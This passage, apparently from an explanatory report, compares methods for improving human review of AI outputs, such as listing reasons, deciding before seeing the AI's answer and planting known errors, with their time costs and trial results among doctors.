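| Listing reasons for and against | Volunteers who answered a student newspaper advertisement | About three minutes per question |
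| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Doctors | About one minute more per case than seeing the AI first |
| Explaining the AI's logic | Experts making predictions | Reading explanations at the start |
| Showing where the AI is weak | Members of the public | Reading one more line per prediction |
| Planting known errors | A chatbot, in Lavinda's trial | One extra review per planted error, plus the work of preparing it |

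The extra minute for doctors who decided first may have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically reliable.

Several of these methods have been tried on people with professional expertise, which is different from skill with AI. Everett and colleagues come closest to testing skilled AI users. About 39% of the doctors in their trial used generative AI at least weekly, but the trial did not measure how well they prompted.

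An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to their redesigned AI. But only 8% of the doctors in their trial had never used such a tool, compared with 32% in the earlier one, so experience may explain part of the gain. Comparing the two trials can't separate its effect from that of the redesign.

Using these methods to improve oversight by people who are good at eliciting output from an agent is still largely a proposal. Some would also take a long time to apply to every output. Listing reasons for and against 100 outputs, at three minutes per output, would take five hours.

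Listing reasons only for the 30 outputs a reviewer doubts most would cut the time to an hour and a half. If this exposed every error among those 30, a reviewer like C in the invented example would find 18 of the 20 errors. A reviewer like B, who is perfectly calibrated but equally sure of every output, would have to choose 30 at random and would find about six.
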